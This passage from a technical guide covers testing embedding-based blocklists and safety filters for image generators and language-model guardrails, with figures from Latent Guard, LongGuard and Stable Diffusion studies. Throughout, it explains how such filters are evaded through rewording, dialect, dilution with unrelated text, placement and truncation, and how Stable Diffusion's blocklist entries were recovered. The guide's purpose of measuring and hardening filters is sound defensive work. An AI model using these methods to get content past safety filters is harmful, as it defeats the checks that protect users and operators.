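Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four other filters. In the table, "plain CLIP similarity" is an ordinary embedding-similarity blocklist, and BERTScore compares texts using token vectors from another encoder. The language model judges each prompt without a blocklist. The first three columns use the 578 concepts from training. Unsafe Diffusion and I2P++ are collections of prompts from other sources. All figures are accuracies, the share of prompts a filter classified correctly.

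| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | Unsafe Diffusion | I2P++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 | 0.472 | 0.485 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 | 0.726 | 0.526 |
| BERTScore | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.509 | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.794 | 0.701 |

The three CoPro sets share the same safe prompts, and each filter uses the same threshold on all three, so any change in a filter's accuracy comes from recall. Half the prompts are safe, so a one-point fall in accuracy means a two-point fall in recall. From explicit to synonym prompts, recall falls by about 8 points for Latent Guard, 14 for plain CLIP similarity and 51 for the keyword list.

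Rewording hurts plain CLIP similarity less than the keyword list, mainly because plain CLIP similarity performs poorly to begin with. Its AUC is only 0.697 even on explicit prompts, which contain the wording of an entry. Latent Guard's AUC is 0.985 on explicit prompts and 0.914 on synonyms, where plain CLIP similarity's is 0.587. Latent Guard's accuracy is almost unchanged on the 145 unseen concepts, at 0.867 for explicit prompts and 0.824 for synonyms. An operator can apparently add entries without retraining, but the unseen concepts came from the same language model as the training concepts and covered the same kinds of harm, so the result is little evidence that Latent Guard could enforce an unrelated entry, such as a ban on boats.

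Most of the improvement on synonyms seems to come from the safe prompts. When Liu and colleagues removed them from training, AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on explicit prompts but from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms, barely above plain CLIP similarity. Replacing cross-attention with a simpler layer lowered the synonym AUC by only 0.006. Cross-attention mattered more for the adversarial prompts, where AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.818 without it. If time is limited, writing good pairs is probably the best way to improve an encoder's handling of synonyms.

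The filter still depends on its list. When the list was cut to a random 10% of its entries, accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.548 on Unsafe Diffusion and from 0.701 to 0.561 on I2P++. On CoPro's explicit prompts it fell only from 0.868 to 0.810, even though about nine tenths of the concepts in those prompts were no longer on the list. Some of the remaining entries may have been similar in meaning to the missing ones. The layer may also have learned what CoPro's banned prompts have in common, which would help much less on other datasets.

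Liu and colleagues also trained a full-input classifier on the same explicit and safe prompts, with the same architecture and unchanged encoder. On Unsafe Diffusion, its accuracy was 0.737, compared with 0.794 for Latent Guard. On I2P++, it was 0.654, compared with 0.701. This is some evidence that comparing prompts with named concepts works better on prompts from new sources than learning a single boundary between safe and unsafe. However, Latent Guard's threshold was tuned separately on each dataset, an advantage the classifier may not have had. The classifier was also trained only on synthetic prompts, and training it on labelled examples from real traffic might change the result.

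For the adversarial column, the optimisation made each altered prompt's CLIP embedding match the original's, without any feedback from Latent Guard. The accuracy of 0.829 therefore shows that Latent Guard withstands text aimed at its encoder, but not that it withstands an adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues warn that their published weights could help someone target Latent Guard directly.

### Independent tests of Latent Guard

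Later tests by other researchers gave much lower figures. Wang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, tested Latent Guard on more than 30,000 prompts and measured a recall of 50.2%, a false positive rate of 14.0% and an AUC of 0.758. With the false positive rate held to 1%, recall fell to 16.9%. The permitted prompts were ordinary photo captions without sensitive words, which should be easy to allow. Latent Guard caught 97% of the abusive prompts from the forum 4chan, but only 25% of the milder banned prompts in I2P, a collection written by real users of image generators.

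This AUC comes from researchers who were comparing the older method with their own and had little reason to get the best out of it. However, it is close to the 0.749 that Liu and colleagues found on I2P++, which combines I2P with harmless captions. The high scores on CoPro may therefore be due in large part to training and test prompts coming from the same language model.

Kim and colleagues, who had no competing blocklist to promote, ran Latent Guard at its default threshold on 2,216 banned and 2,400 permitted prompts, first in standard English and then in each dialect. As a control, they added random typos to the standard prompts until the CLIP embeddings had moved as far as they had with the dialect. The table gives the resulting rates in per cent.

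| English dialect | Recall | Recall with matched typos | False positive rate | False positive rate with matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 37.3 | – | 3.8 | – |
| African American | 52.4 | 33.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Chicano | 45.2 | 34.7 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 41.9 | 34.7 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Indian | 34.6 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Jamaican | 41.7 | 35.8 | 6.5 | 8.9 |

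Rewording raised recall in four of the five dialects, whereas typos lowered it every time. The distance a rewording moves the embedding therefore does not determine whether the filter becomes more or less likely to block it. For African American and Singaporean English, the false positive rate also more than doubled, so the filter would block more harmless prompts from speakers of these dialects. Typos alone produced most of that increase. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service, which is not a similarity blocklist, caught less banned content in most of the dialects.

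A rewording test should therefore include dialects in both its banned and its permitted examples. A language model wrote the prompts in this study, and no native speakers checked them, so the exact rates may not hold for real users.

### How sensitive current encoders are to paraphrase

Encoders newer than CLIP still respond to wording as well as meaning. Frank and Afli used a language model to paraphrase standard test data and measured how the performance of five encoders changed. Agreement between the encoders' and people's similarity rankings fell by an average of 3.9 points out of 100 across nine collections of sentence pairs. The score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the five on the original text, fell from 84.9 to 79.9. On a task that sorts bank customers' questions by intent, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Frank and Afli suggest that classification relies on keywords that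 paraphrasing removes.

Larger encoders were not more robust to rewording. The Qwen3 version with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points on the sentence pairs, while the versions with 4 billion and 8 billion lost 5.5 and 5.0, though they still scored higher overall. Text length may matter more than encoder size. Performance did not fall on average on the one collection of long texts (mean length 461 words), perhaps because replacing a single word has more effect in a short sentence.

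Some of the measured loss may come from imperfect paraphrases. A model rated the English paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals, so the human ratings no longer fitted every pair exactly. In a preliminary comparison, paraphrasers that changed more words generally caused larger losses. Reports of paraphrase tests should therefore state how much of the wording changed.

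A fall of only four or five points is compatible with API7's finding that most encoders missed the majority of banned inputs phrased in unrelated words, because ranking agreement can stay high while every paraphrase scores a little lower. If explicit inputs score between 0.70 and 0.80 and paraphrasing lowers every score by 0.08, the ranking does not change, but a filter with a threshold of 0.72 misses all the paraphrases. An encoder's benchmark score therefore cannot replace a test at the filter's actual threshold.

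### Testing across languages

An operator whose blocklist entries are in English but whose users write in other languages needs an encoder that places translations near each other. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) rates encoders on this from 0 to 1 by comparing how widely embeddings spread across languages with how widely they spread within one. Only encoders trained on pairs of translations or on judging similarity of meaning reached 0.60, which the paper treats as strong alignment. It warns that an encoder can do well on multilingual tasks and still score below 0.50.

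Good results in one language do not guarantee good results in another. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-Embedding aligned German with English very well but might do worse on French and Hindi than models built for generating translations. A rewording test should therefore include translations into every language the filter will process in appreciable volume.

The average similarity between translations can be misleading because some encoders give almost any two sentences a high score. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, also uses the cosine gap, which subtracts the average similarity over all possible pairs:

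gap = average of cos(s_i, t_i) − average of cos(s_i, t_j) over all i and j,

where s_i is the embedding of a sentence and t_i that of its translation. Suppose one encoder gives translations an average of 0.85 and all pairs an average of 0.78, while another gives 0.60 and 0.10. The first has the higher similarity, but its gap is 0.07 and the second's is 0.50. The second leaves far more room for a threshold between translations and unrelated sentences.

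Alignment between languages matters more for a blocklist than for a classifier. Tan and colleagues got their best classifier from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, although two other encoders aligned the languages as well or better. They attribute this to the classifier's ability to learn to group banned sentences in different languages even when the encoder places them apart. A blocklist has no such training step, so if the encoder places a Tamil sentence far from its English translation, an English entry will miss it. The operator can add a Tamil entry, preferably written by a Tamil speaker, and set its threshold using permitted Tamil inputs.

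## Testing against unrelated added material

A dilution test keeps the banned wording unchanged and adds unrelated material around it, so any loss of recall comes from the added material. Testers can compare the results with a simple model's prediction of how quickly similarity should fall.

### A toy model of dilution

Suppose an encoder gives each part of an input a vector of length 1 and adds the vectors up. One part is banned, and its vector b is identical to the entry's. The other m parts are distractors, with vectors d₁ to d_m at right angles to b and to each other. Before scaling, the input's embedding is

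v = b + d₁ + … + d_m.

The dot product of v and b is 1, because b · b = 1 and all the other products are 0. The squared length of v is 1 + m, because each vector contributes 1. The similarity to the entry is therefore

cos(v, b) = 1/√(1 + m).

This is 0.71 for one distractor, 0.50 for three and 0.38 for six. The first distractor costs 0.29, and the sixth only 0.03.

If the distractors all share one direction d, the sum is b + md and the similarity is 1/√(1 + m²), which is 0.32 for three distractors and 0.16 for six. The similarity falls faster than it does with distractors at right angles to each other, because m unit vectors in one direction add up to a length of m rather than √m. In this model, six paragraphs about onion soup dilute a banned sentence more than six paragraphs about six different subjects.

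Banned text seldom matches an entry exactly. If it has a similarity of s on its own, the filter still blocks it among m unrelated distractors as long as s/√(1 + m) is at least the threshold t, which means

m ≤ (s/t)² − 1.

For the yacht sentence, with a similarity of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.80, the limit is about 0.35, so even one distractor of equal weight is too many. Since s cannot exceed 1, no filter with a threshold above 0.71 can still block a sentence in this model once a distractor of equal weight is added.

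The model also assumes that unrelated texts have a similarity of 0, but some encoders give them 0.7 or more. If any two unrelated parts have a similarity of c, the diluted banned input scores √((1 + mc)/(1 + m)). A permitted input made of 1 + m unrelated parts scores c√((1 + m)/(1 + mc)). The table shows both scores for c = 0.75.

| Distractors | Banned input, c = 0 | Banned input, c = 0.75 | Permitted input of the same length, c = 0.75 |
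|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

With the second encoder, the banned input's score never falls below 0.87, but permitted inputs' scores rise towards the same value as the inputs get longer. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.25 to 0.04, which an operator who looked only at the banned scores would miss.

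Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version. If an embedding is the average of k vectors of length 1, its mean similarity to them is

√(1 − D(k − 1)/k),

where D is the average distance between the parts (1 minus their cosine similarity). When the parts are all at right angles, D is 1 and the formula gives 1/√k, as in the toy model. When they are identical, D is 0 and nothing is lost. What matters is how much the parts differ, and length has no effect of its own.

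### How real encoders depart from the model

Most current encoders are transformers, in which a sentence's contribution to the document's embedding also depends on the text around it. A weighted sum of the sentence embeddings is still a fair approximation. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) approximated document embeddings this way. Across eight encoders and five collections of text, the best weights accounted for 88% of the variation on average. This figure somewhat overstates the accuracy, because they fitted the weights to the same embeddings they were approximating.

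Gao and colleagues found that added content reduces search accuracy more than added length does. They searched for each of 1,000 sentences in a collection where they had lengthened every sentence. When they lengthened the sentences by repeating each one up to ten times, the search still almost always ranked the right text first. When they instead joined each sentence to one other, the search ranked the right text first only about 70% of the time, and less often as they added more sentences. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because the joined texts shared sentences and the search could be marked wrong for returning another text that contained the same sentence.

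The toy model is least accurate about position. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues, 2026) joined unrelated Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens in every possible order and compared each article's embedding with that of the whole document. The table gives average similarities for three articles in one language. The toy model predicts 0.58 in every position.

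| Encoder and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The similarities, averaged over the three positions, are between 0.54 and 0.70, close to the prediction. But the first article has a far more than proportional influence on the document's embedding, especially in German. In mixed-language documents, English articles remained well represented even in later positions, so a long English passage could dilute a German one more than a long German passage could dilute an English one.

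The same bias appears when the added material is meaningless. Lee and colleagues inserted Latin placeholder text about a fifth as long as the document. If the encoder weighted each part by its length, similarity to the original would be 0.98 wherever the text was inserted. The measured similarity depended on how the encoder represents word order. With learned position vectors, it was 0.885 after an insertion at the start and 0.963 after one at the end. With rotary encoding, another common method, it was 0.819 and 0.968. With ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens, it was 0.981 and 0.999.

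Lee and colleagues suspect that training causes the bias. Developers usually cut overlong training texts at the end, so encoders are trained more on early positions. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of each document, earlier sentences still had larger weights, which rules out the explanation that writers put the important things first. However, the correlation between position and weight was weak, at −0.08 to −0.13. A linear correlation may understate a bias that mostly affects the opening.

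Image-text encoders have the same problem with much shorter texts. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put one to five copies of a short, uninformative sentence in front of picture captions. Every encoder they tried became worse at matching captions to pictures, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 became much worse. Just swapping the first two sentences of the captions lowered SigLIP2's score by 8.5 percentage points.

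Changing how an encoder distributes its attention can reduce the bias. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided the text into blocks of tokens and made mGTE give each block the same total attention when it formed the document's embedding. This took two passes through the encoder and no training. The embedding became more similar to the later articles and less similar to the first. This would make a blocklist less sensitive to the position of a banned passage, but one vector would still represent all three articles.

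Length can also change the scores of permitted inputs. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and measured the average similarity between different comments. It rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 with BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. The rise may be smaller in a blocklist, where only the input gets longer, but a BGE threshold set on short inputs is likely to produce more false positives on long ones.

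Similarity does not fall in proportion to the amount of added text. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) inserted irrelevant text into documents, or removed text, and scored five commercial encoders on how closely similarity followed the size of the change, with 1 meaning a perfectly proportional fall. The encoders scored 0.73 to 0.79, while a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.905. A low score is not always bad for a blocklist, because an encoder that ignored irrelevant text would also score poorly. But it does mean that an operator cannot measure the drop in similarity at one length and calculate the drop at other lengths by proportion.

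### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

Dilution also affects blocklists that check pictures, and the best-known example is the filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It compares its 17 entries with the generated picture, not the prompt, so extra words in a prompt matter only if they change what the picture shows. The filter replaces any blocked picture with a black image.

Rando and colleagues use the term "prompt dilution" for adding details to a prompt that are unrelated to its explicit part. One of their diluted prompts got explicit pictures past the filter about half the time. Their explanation is that a picture with many details, only some of them explicit, has an embedding far from that of a single explicit word. They demonstrated this with examples but did not vary the amount of detail step by step, so the study is good evidence that the weakness exists but gives no recall curve.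 The extra details may also have made the explicit part of each picture smaller or less explicit.

The toy model suggests that a small amount of unrelated material can get a picture past such a filter. Suppose an explicit picture has a similarity of 0.25 to an entry whose threshold is 0.20. The filter blocks it until m exceeds 0.56, or a little over half a distractor. If the picture also matches one of the filter's three extra entries for children, the threshold drops to 0.19 and the limit rises to only 0.73. Rando and colleagues suspect that dilution also affects matches with these extra entries. If so, the lower thresholds might never apply.

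Lowering all the thresholds further would catch more diluted pictures, but the filter already had false positives. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump and matched some abstract images to entries for nudity and for children.

The filter also let violence and gore through even without dilution, including violence against children, because all 17 entries concerned sex or nudity. A tester should therefore run undiluted examples of every banned category first. If recall on a category is already close to zero, the list needs new entries for it.

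Rando and colleagues embedded lists of ordinary and offensive words and looked for matches with the published embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 entries exactly and came close on the other two, in about a minute of computation on one graphics card. After releasing the paper, they learned that a little-known public repository already contained a plain list of the entries. An operator who publishes embeddings should assume that others can read the entries, particularly short ones.

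Later research on CLIP supports the idea that a picture's other contents can hide the part that matters. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP models photographs of two objects and had them choose the right description from four. The version in Stable Diffusion's filter was right 94.2% of the time when the main object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was off to one side or underneath. Other versions did much worse. The vectors for individual patches of the picture still carried information about the object near the edge, but much of it was lost when the encoder combined them into one embedding. Drawing red boxes around the objects helped several versions, but the filter's version stayed at 76.7% for off-centre objects and fell to 87.6% for central ones.

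The number and prominence of objects in a picture also matter. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) describes examples in which CLIP barely registered a person in a picture dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested how well simple classifiers could identify the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's embeddings of artificial scenes. Their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, which is still well above chance. In a crowded picture, a trained classifier might therefore find banned content that a comparison with one word would miss.

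Rando and colleagues suggest improving the filter by checking segments of the picture separately, fine-tuning CLIP to give explicit content more weight, and adding a filter on prompts. They also argue that removing explicit pictures from the generator's training data would probably work better than any filter on its output. The study covers version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, so its results do not apply to the filters of later image generators. Some later research filters, including Latent Guard, check the prompt and are trained to compare it with the blocklist entries.

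### Measuring recall against length

Many applications add retrieved documents to a user's question before passing it to a language model, and a filter may check the combined text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia documents made trained safety filters more likely to label text "safe". This reduced false positives on harmless questions but also made the filters miss unsafe ones.

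The most thorough test of this kind so far also concerns trained filters. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 language models that classify content, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. These models read every token instead of comparing the input with a list of entries, so their results do not predict a blocklist's recall. The same design would work just as well for testing a blocklist.

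Over all 15 settings, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The share of safe texts that the models correctly allowed fell by only 1.3 points. The averages hide large differences, as these recall figures in per cent show:

| Model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
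| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

PolyGuard looks robust at 4,096 words but loses another 37 points by 32,768, so a test that stopped at the shorter length would have missed this drop. Some of the loss at the longest setting comes from missing or unreadable verdicts rather than wrong ones. WildGuard gave no readable verdict on 40% of those inputs, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

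To separate dilution from length, they also filled the input with copies of the unsafe text. Excluding the two loose settings, average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from the unsafe text's shrinking share of the input. In a further check of six models, recall was 47.8% when the models had access to the whole input and 70.2% when they had access to only the unsafe text. It was 24.0% when they had access to only the same amount of random filler, so shortening the input does not help unless the unsafe part remains.

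An operator can build a similar test for a blocklist:

1. Take at least 200 banned inputs, including some from every category, and record which ones the filter blocks on their own.
2. Collect neutral filler from permitted traffic. Remove anything banned, but otherwise choose at random, because picking passages with low scores would exaggerate the loss. Filler full of keywords from a permitted topic belongs in a separate test, which matters more for trained classifiers.
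3. Add filler until each input is two, four, eight and sixteen times its original length. Put the banned part at the start, in the middle and at the end in turn. Use filler on one subject in some runs and on several in others.
4. Make two controls at each length, one that repeats the banned input and one that contains only permitted text.
5. Run everything at the live threshold and plot recall and the false positive rate against length.

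For the website that bans boats, part of the result might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Length, as a multiple of the banned input | Recall, banned part first | Recall, banned part last | Recall, banned input repeated | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 45% | 28% | 89% | 2% |
| 16 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 4% |

Repetition hardly changes recall, so dilution causes most of the loss. Recall is lower when the banned part comes last, which suggests a position bias. The zero at the bottom might continue the same decline, or the encoder might not process text that far into the input. The false positive rate rises with length, so the operator cannot simply lower the threshold for long inputs. Scoring parts of the input separately is a more direct fix.

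With 200 inputs, a recall near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so small bumps in the curve mean little. The operator can also calculate overall recall by weighting the curve by how often each length occurs in practice. If 70% of banned inputs arrive alone, 20% at twice their length and 10% at four times, all with the banned part first, overall recall is 0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 74% + 0.1 × 45%, or about 82%. This average only describes people who are not trying to get past the filter. An adaptive attacker can choose the length, so the lowest point on the curve is a better guide to recall against one.

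For pictures, the tester can vary the size and position of the banned object. Chew and colleagues placed objects of fixed sizes in the central cell or the outer ring of a grid, against a textured background. The two encoders they plotted recognised larger objects more often, but still did better with objects in the centre. With photographs of boats, the same design would show how small or how close to the edge a boat can be before the filter misses it.

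### Checking for truncation

Encoders have a maximum input length, and many systems silently cut off anything beyond it. The toy model does not cover this case, because the missing text has no effect on the embedding. The limit is 77 tokens (about three or four sentences) for CLIP's text encoder, 64 for SigLIP's, and 8,192 for both jina-v3 and mGTE. Truncation may explain some of SigLIP's losses in the caption test by Lavoie and colleagues, since the extra sentences would have pushed the end of some captions past 64 tokens.

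A filter's input-length limit is harmless if the model behind it reads no further than the filter does. A CLIP-based prompt filter that reads only the first 77 tokens misses nothing through truncation if the image generator has the same limit. The same filter would leave nearly all of a long input unchecked if it were placed in front of a language model that reads thousands of tokens.

To find the encoder's input limit, the operator can embed a long neutral text, change only its last sentence and embed it again. If the two embeddings are identical, the encoder did not process that sentence. Repeating the test with changes closer to the start shows where the cutoff is. The operator should run the test through the whole filter, since the gateway may cut the text before it reaches the encoder. Some encoder services return an error if the text is too long, so the operator also needs to know whether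 the gateway then blocks the input or lets it through unchecked.

Pictures can lose material in a similar way. The standard preparation for CLIP models, which Chew and colleagues describe, shrinks a picture until its shorter side fits and then keeps only the central square. A widescreen 16:9 picture loses 44% of its width, and a boat in the cropped part cannot affect the score. Shrinking the whole picture to fit and filling the remaining space with a plain colour would keep the boat in view, though smaller.

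## Scoring parts of the input separately

The main repair for dilution is to cut the input into overlapping pieces, called windows, and score each one as if it were a complete input. The filter then acts on the highest score:

score(x) = the largest value of cos(f(w), f(c)), over all windows w of x and all entries c.

On the website that bans boats, adding the onion soup recipe lowered the yacht sentence's score to 0.75, below the threshold of 0.80. The yacht sentence scores 0.93 again when it has its own window, so the filter blocks the text.

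### What windows protect against

The encoder has to process each window independently, so that the yacht window's embedding depends only on the words inside it. Adding text about soup elsewhere then doesn't change that embedding, and the extra windows can raise the maximum score but not lower it. The filter loses this protection if the encoder reads the whole document first and the filter then averages the token vectors within each window, because those vectors already depend on the surrounding text.

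If windows are L tokens long and a new one starts every s tokens, any passage of up to L − s + 1 tokens fits inside at least one window. With windows of 100 tokens starting every 50, that limit is 51 tokens, but a banned sentence of 10 tokens would still share its window with 90 tokens of other text. Windows should therefore be about as long as the passages the operator wants to catch, which may require two or three lengths. Text added at the start of the input can also shift a banned sentence to a different place in its window. Cutting at the ends of sentences prevents this, since complete sentences added before or after a banned one leave it intact.

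Windows don't help much when filler is interleaved with the banned words, because every window that contains banned words then contains filler too. In the toy model of dilution, equal amounts of filler and banned words reduce the similarity by 29%, however short the windows are.

A banned meaning can also be spread across several windows. If the website banned only dogs on boats, the text "Our neighbours took the boat out on Sunday. The dog went too." would break the rule, although neither sentence does by itself. Scoring the whole input as one more window may catch such cases when the input is short.

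For pictures, the windows are overlapping crops, similar to the segments Rando and colleagues suggested for Stable Diffusion's filter. Crops half as wide and half as high as the picture, starting a quarter of its width or height apart, form a three-by-three grid. Any object up to a quarter of the picture's width and height appears whole in at least one crop, where it fills four times as large a share of the area as in the full picture. The filter should also score the whole picture, since larger objects may not fit in any crop.

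### The cost in false positives and recall

Every window is another chance for a false positive. If each permitted window has a probability p of reaching the threshold, and the windows are independent, the filter blocks a permitted input of n windows with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Windows per input | Permitted inputs blocked at 0.1% per window | Rate per window that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
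| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.020% |
| 500 | 39% | 0.0020% |

Fifty windows of 100 tokens, each starting 50 tokens after the previous one, cover 2,550 tokens, or roughly four pages. The encoder processes 5,000 tokens, about twice as many as when it embeds the whole text once, and the filter computes 50 times as many dot products.

Real windows are not independent, because they overlap and usually share a subject. The false-positive rate for a whole input cannot exceed n × p, which is 5.0% for 50 windows, so the independent case is close to the worst case. False positives tend to cluster in a few inputs. A history of a port might produce dozens, while most other documents produce none. The operator should therefore run complete permitted inputs through the filter, record each one's highest window score, and set the threshold from those scores.

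A stricter threshold lowers recall. Suppose the scores of permitted windows follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and those of banned windows follow one with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08. For inputs of one window, a threshold of 0.63 gives a false positive rate of 1% and recall of 98%. For inputs of 50 independent windows, one of them banned, keeping the false positive rate at 1% requires a threshold of 0.75, which lowers recall to about 72%. That may still be far higher than the recall from a single embedding of all four pages.

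Using the stricter threshold only for long inputs would let anyone raise the threshold by adding text, which would bring dilution back in another form. A safer option is to keep one threshold for all lengths and send the inputs it flags to a slower, more accurate check. *PGuard* (2026) supports this arrangement. Its filter, designed for language models that also handle images, scores all traffic token by token and passes only flagged content to a separate reasoning model.

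### From good-word attacks to judging a message by its parts

Email filters had a similar weakness two decades ago. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gave each word a weight and added the weights up. The weight of a word was

log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate email)],

which is positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate email. A suspicious word with a weight of +3 and six ordinary ones with weights of −0.5 therefore cancel out.

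Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) found that adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate email got half of the blocked spam past either of two statistical filters. A sender who could test messages against the filter needed only 30 words. Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy they found. Filters retrained on the altered messages caught about as much spam as before, although the new test messages used words from the same lists.

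Random dictionary words didn't help the spammers and even made messages look more like spam. A blocklist that uses pooled embeddings is more vulnerable to such padding, because almost any unrelated material dilutes the embedding. It also has no word weights that retraining could correct.

Later researchers tried judging a message by its parts. In multiple-instance learning, each training example is a collection of parts, and only the collection has a label. The usual assumption is that a collection is positive if at least one part is. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, applied this to email. Their filter estimates a probability p_j that each part is spam and combines the estimates as

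P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A message with one suspicious half at 0.9 and one harmless half at 0.1 gets a combined probability of 0.91, whereas averaging would give 0.5. The formula has the same form as the one for false positives across windows, so many mildly suspicious parts can also together trigger a block.

They tested several ways of dividing emails, using a set of 36,674 and training on older messages and testing on newer ones. They added as many as 500 words to half of the spam and fixed precision at 90%. The last column gives estimated recall on the altered half, assuming that recall on the unaltered half did not change.

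| How the filter divides a message | Recall, nothing added | Recall, 500 words added | Estimated recall on altered spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 98.6% | 56.7% | 15% |
| Two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 37% |
| Suspicious, neutral and ordinary words | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89% |

Dividing messages into halves worked until the added text was long enough to spill into both. A filter should therefore use windows of a fixed length, with more windows for longer messages. Interleaving the 500 words with the message was more damaging. It reduced recall with halves to 50.6%, which implies that the filter caught only about 4% of the altered spam.

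Grouping words by type avoids this problem because their position no longer matters. The gain comes from separating the suspicious words from the rest. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded everything except the suspicious words, added words had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7%. The filter apparently needed the other words to recognise about a fifth of the spam. In a harsher test, they took every legitimate-looking word that the filter used and added them all to each spam message. Recall with grouped words fell to 74.3%, and they considered every version of the filter defeated for practical purposes.

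### Classifiers whose score can only rise

A monotone classifier's score never falls when someone adds material to the input. A windowed blocklist is monotone as long as the additions leave its existing windows intact. Researchers have mostly studied monotone classifiers for malware detection, because attackers can easily add harmless code to a program but risk breaking it if they remove any. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that any detector that withstands such additions is equivalent to a monotone classifier applied to suitably recoded inputs.

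*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a monotone detector for Android apps that is close in design to a windowed blocklist. It represents an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeds each string separately, and a small trained network converts each embedding into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest number from any string. The final score is a weighted sum of these 200 maximums.

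A detector that keeps the largest number in each position also needs non-negative weights to be monotone. Suppose a malicious string gives (0.9, 0.1), a harmless string gives (0.2, 0.7), and the score is the first number minus the second. The malicious string alone scores 0.8, but adding the harmless string changes the numbers to (0.9, 0.7) and lowers the score to 0.2. A blocklist operator should score each window separately and take the maximum score. If the operator instead merged the windows' embeddings by their largest numbers and computed one cosine similarity, added text could still lower the score.

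Herzog and colleagues tested this on 30 months of apps, updating the detector every month. When the final weights could be negative, the detector had an F-score of 48.1%, but an attacker with full knowledge of it could add harmless code to the malware it had detected and get 96.5% of it through. None got through the monotone version, which had no negative weights, but its F-score was only 38.4%. When the attacker altered all the malware and the altered samples also entered the monthly updates, the F-score of the version with negative weights fell to 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how far the attacker went. The monotone version stayed at 38.4%, so it had the higher F-score only under attack.

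The guarantee also covers only additions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers did best when attackers could only insert material, but classifiers trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better against unrestricted changes. Rewording does more than add text, so the guarantee does not cover it, and a monotone blocklist is no better at recognising a rewording than its encoder is.

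If a score is monotonic, meaning that adding words can never lower it, then context can never make a phrase count as harmless. Suppose a policy bans advice to double a medicine's dose. "Take twice the dose" violates the policy, but "The website was wrong to say 'take twice the dose'" does not. The second sentence must still score at least as high as the first. A windowed blocklist can avoid this if one window holds the whole sentence and the embedding reflects the correction, but not if the correction comes a page later.

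*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Simpler probes flagged harmless conversations about game strategy because of isolated keywords, while a probe that used more of the context correctly allowed them.

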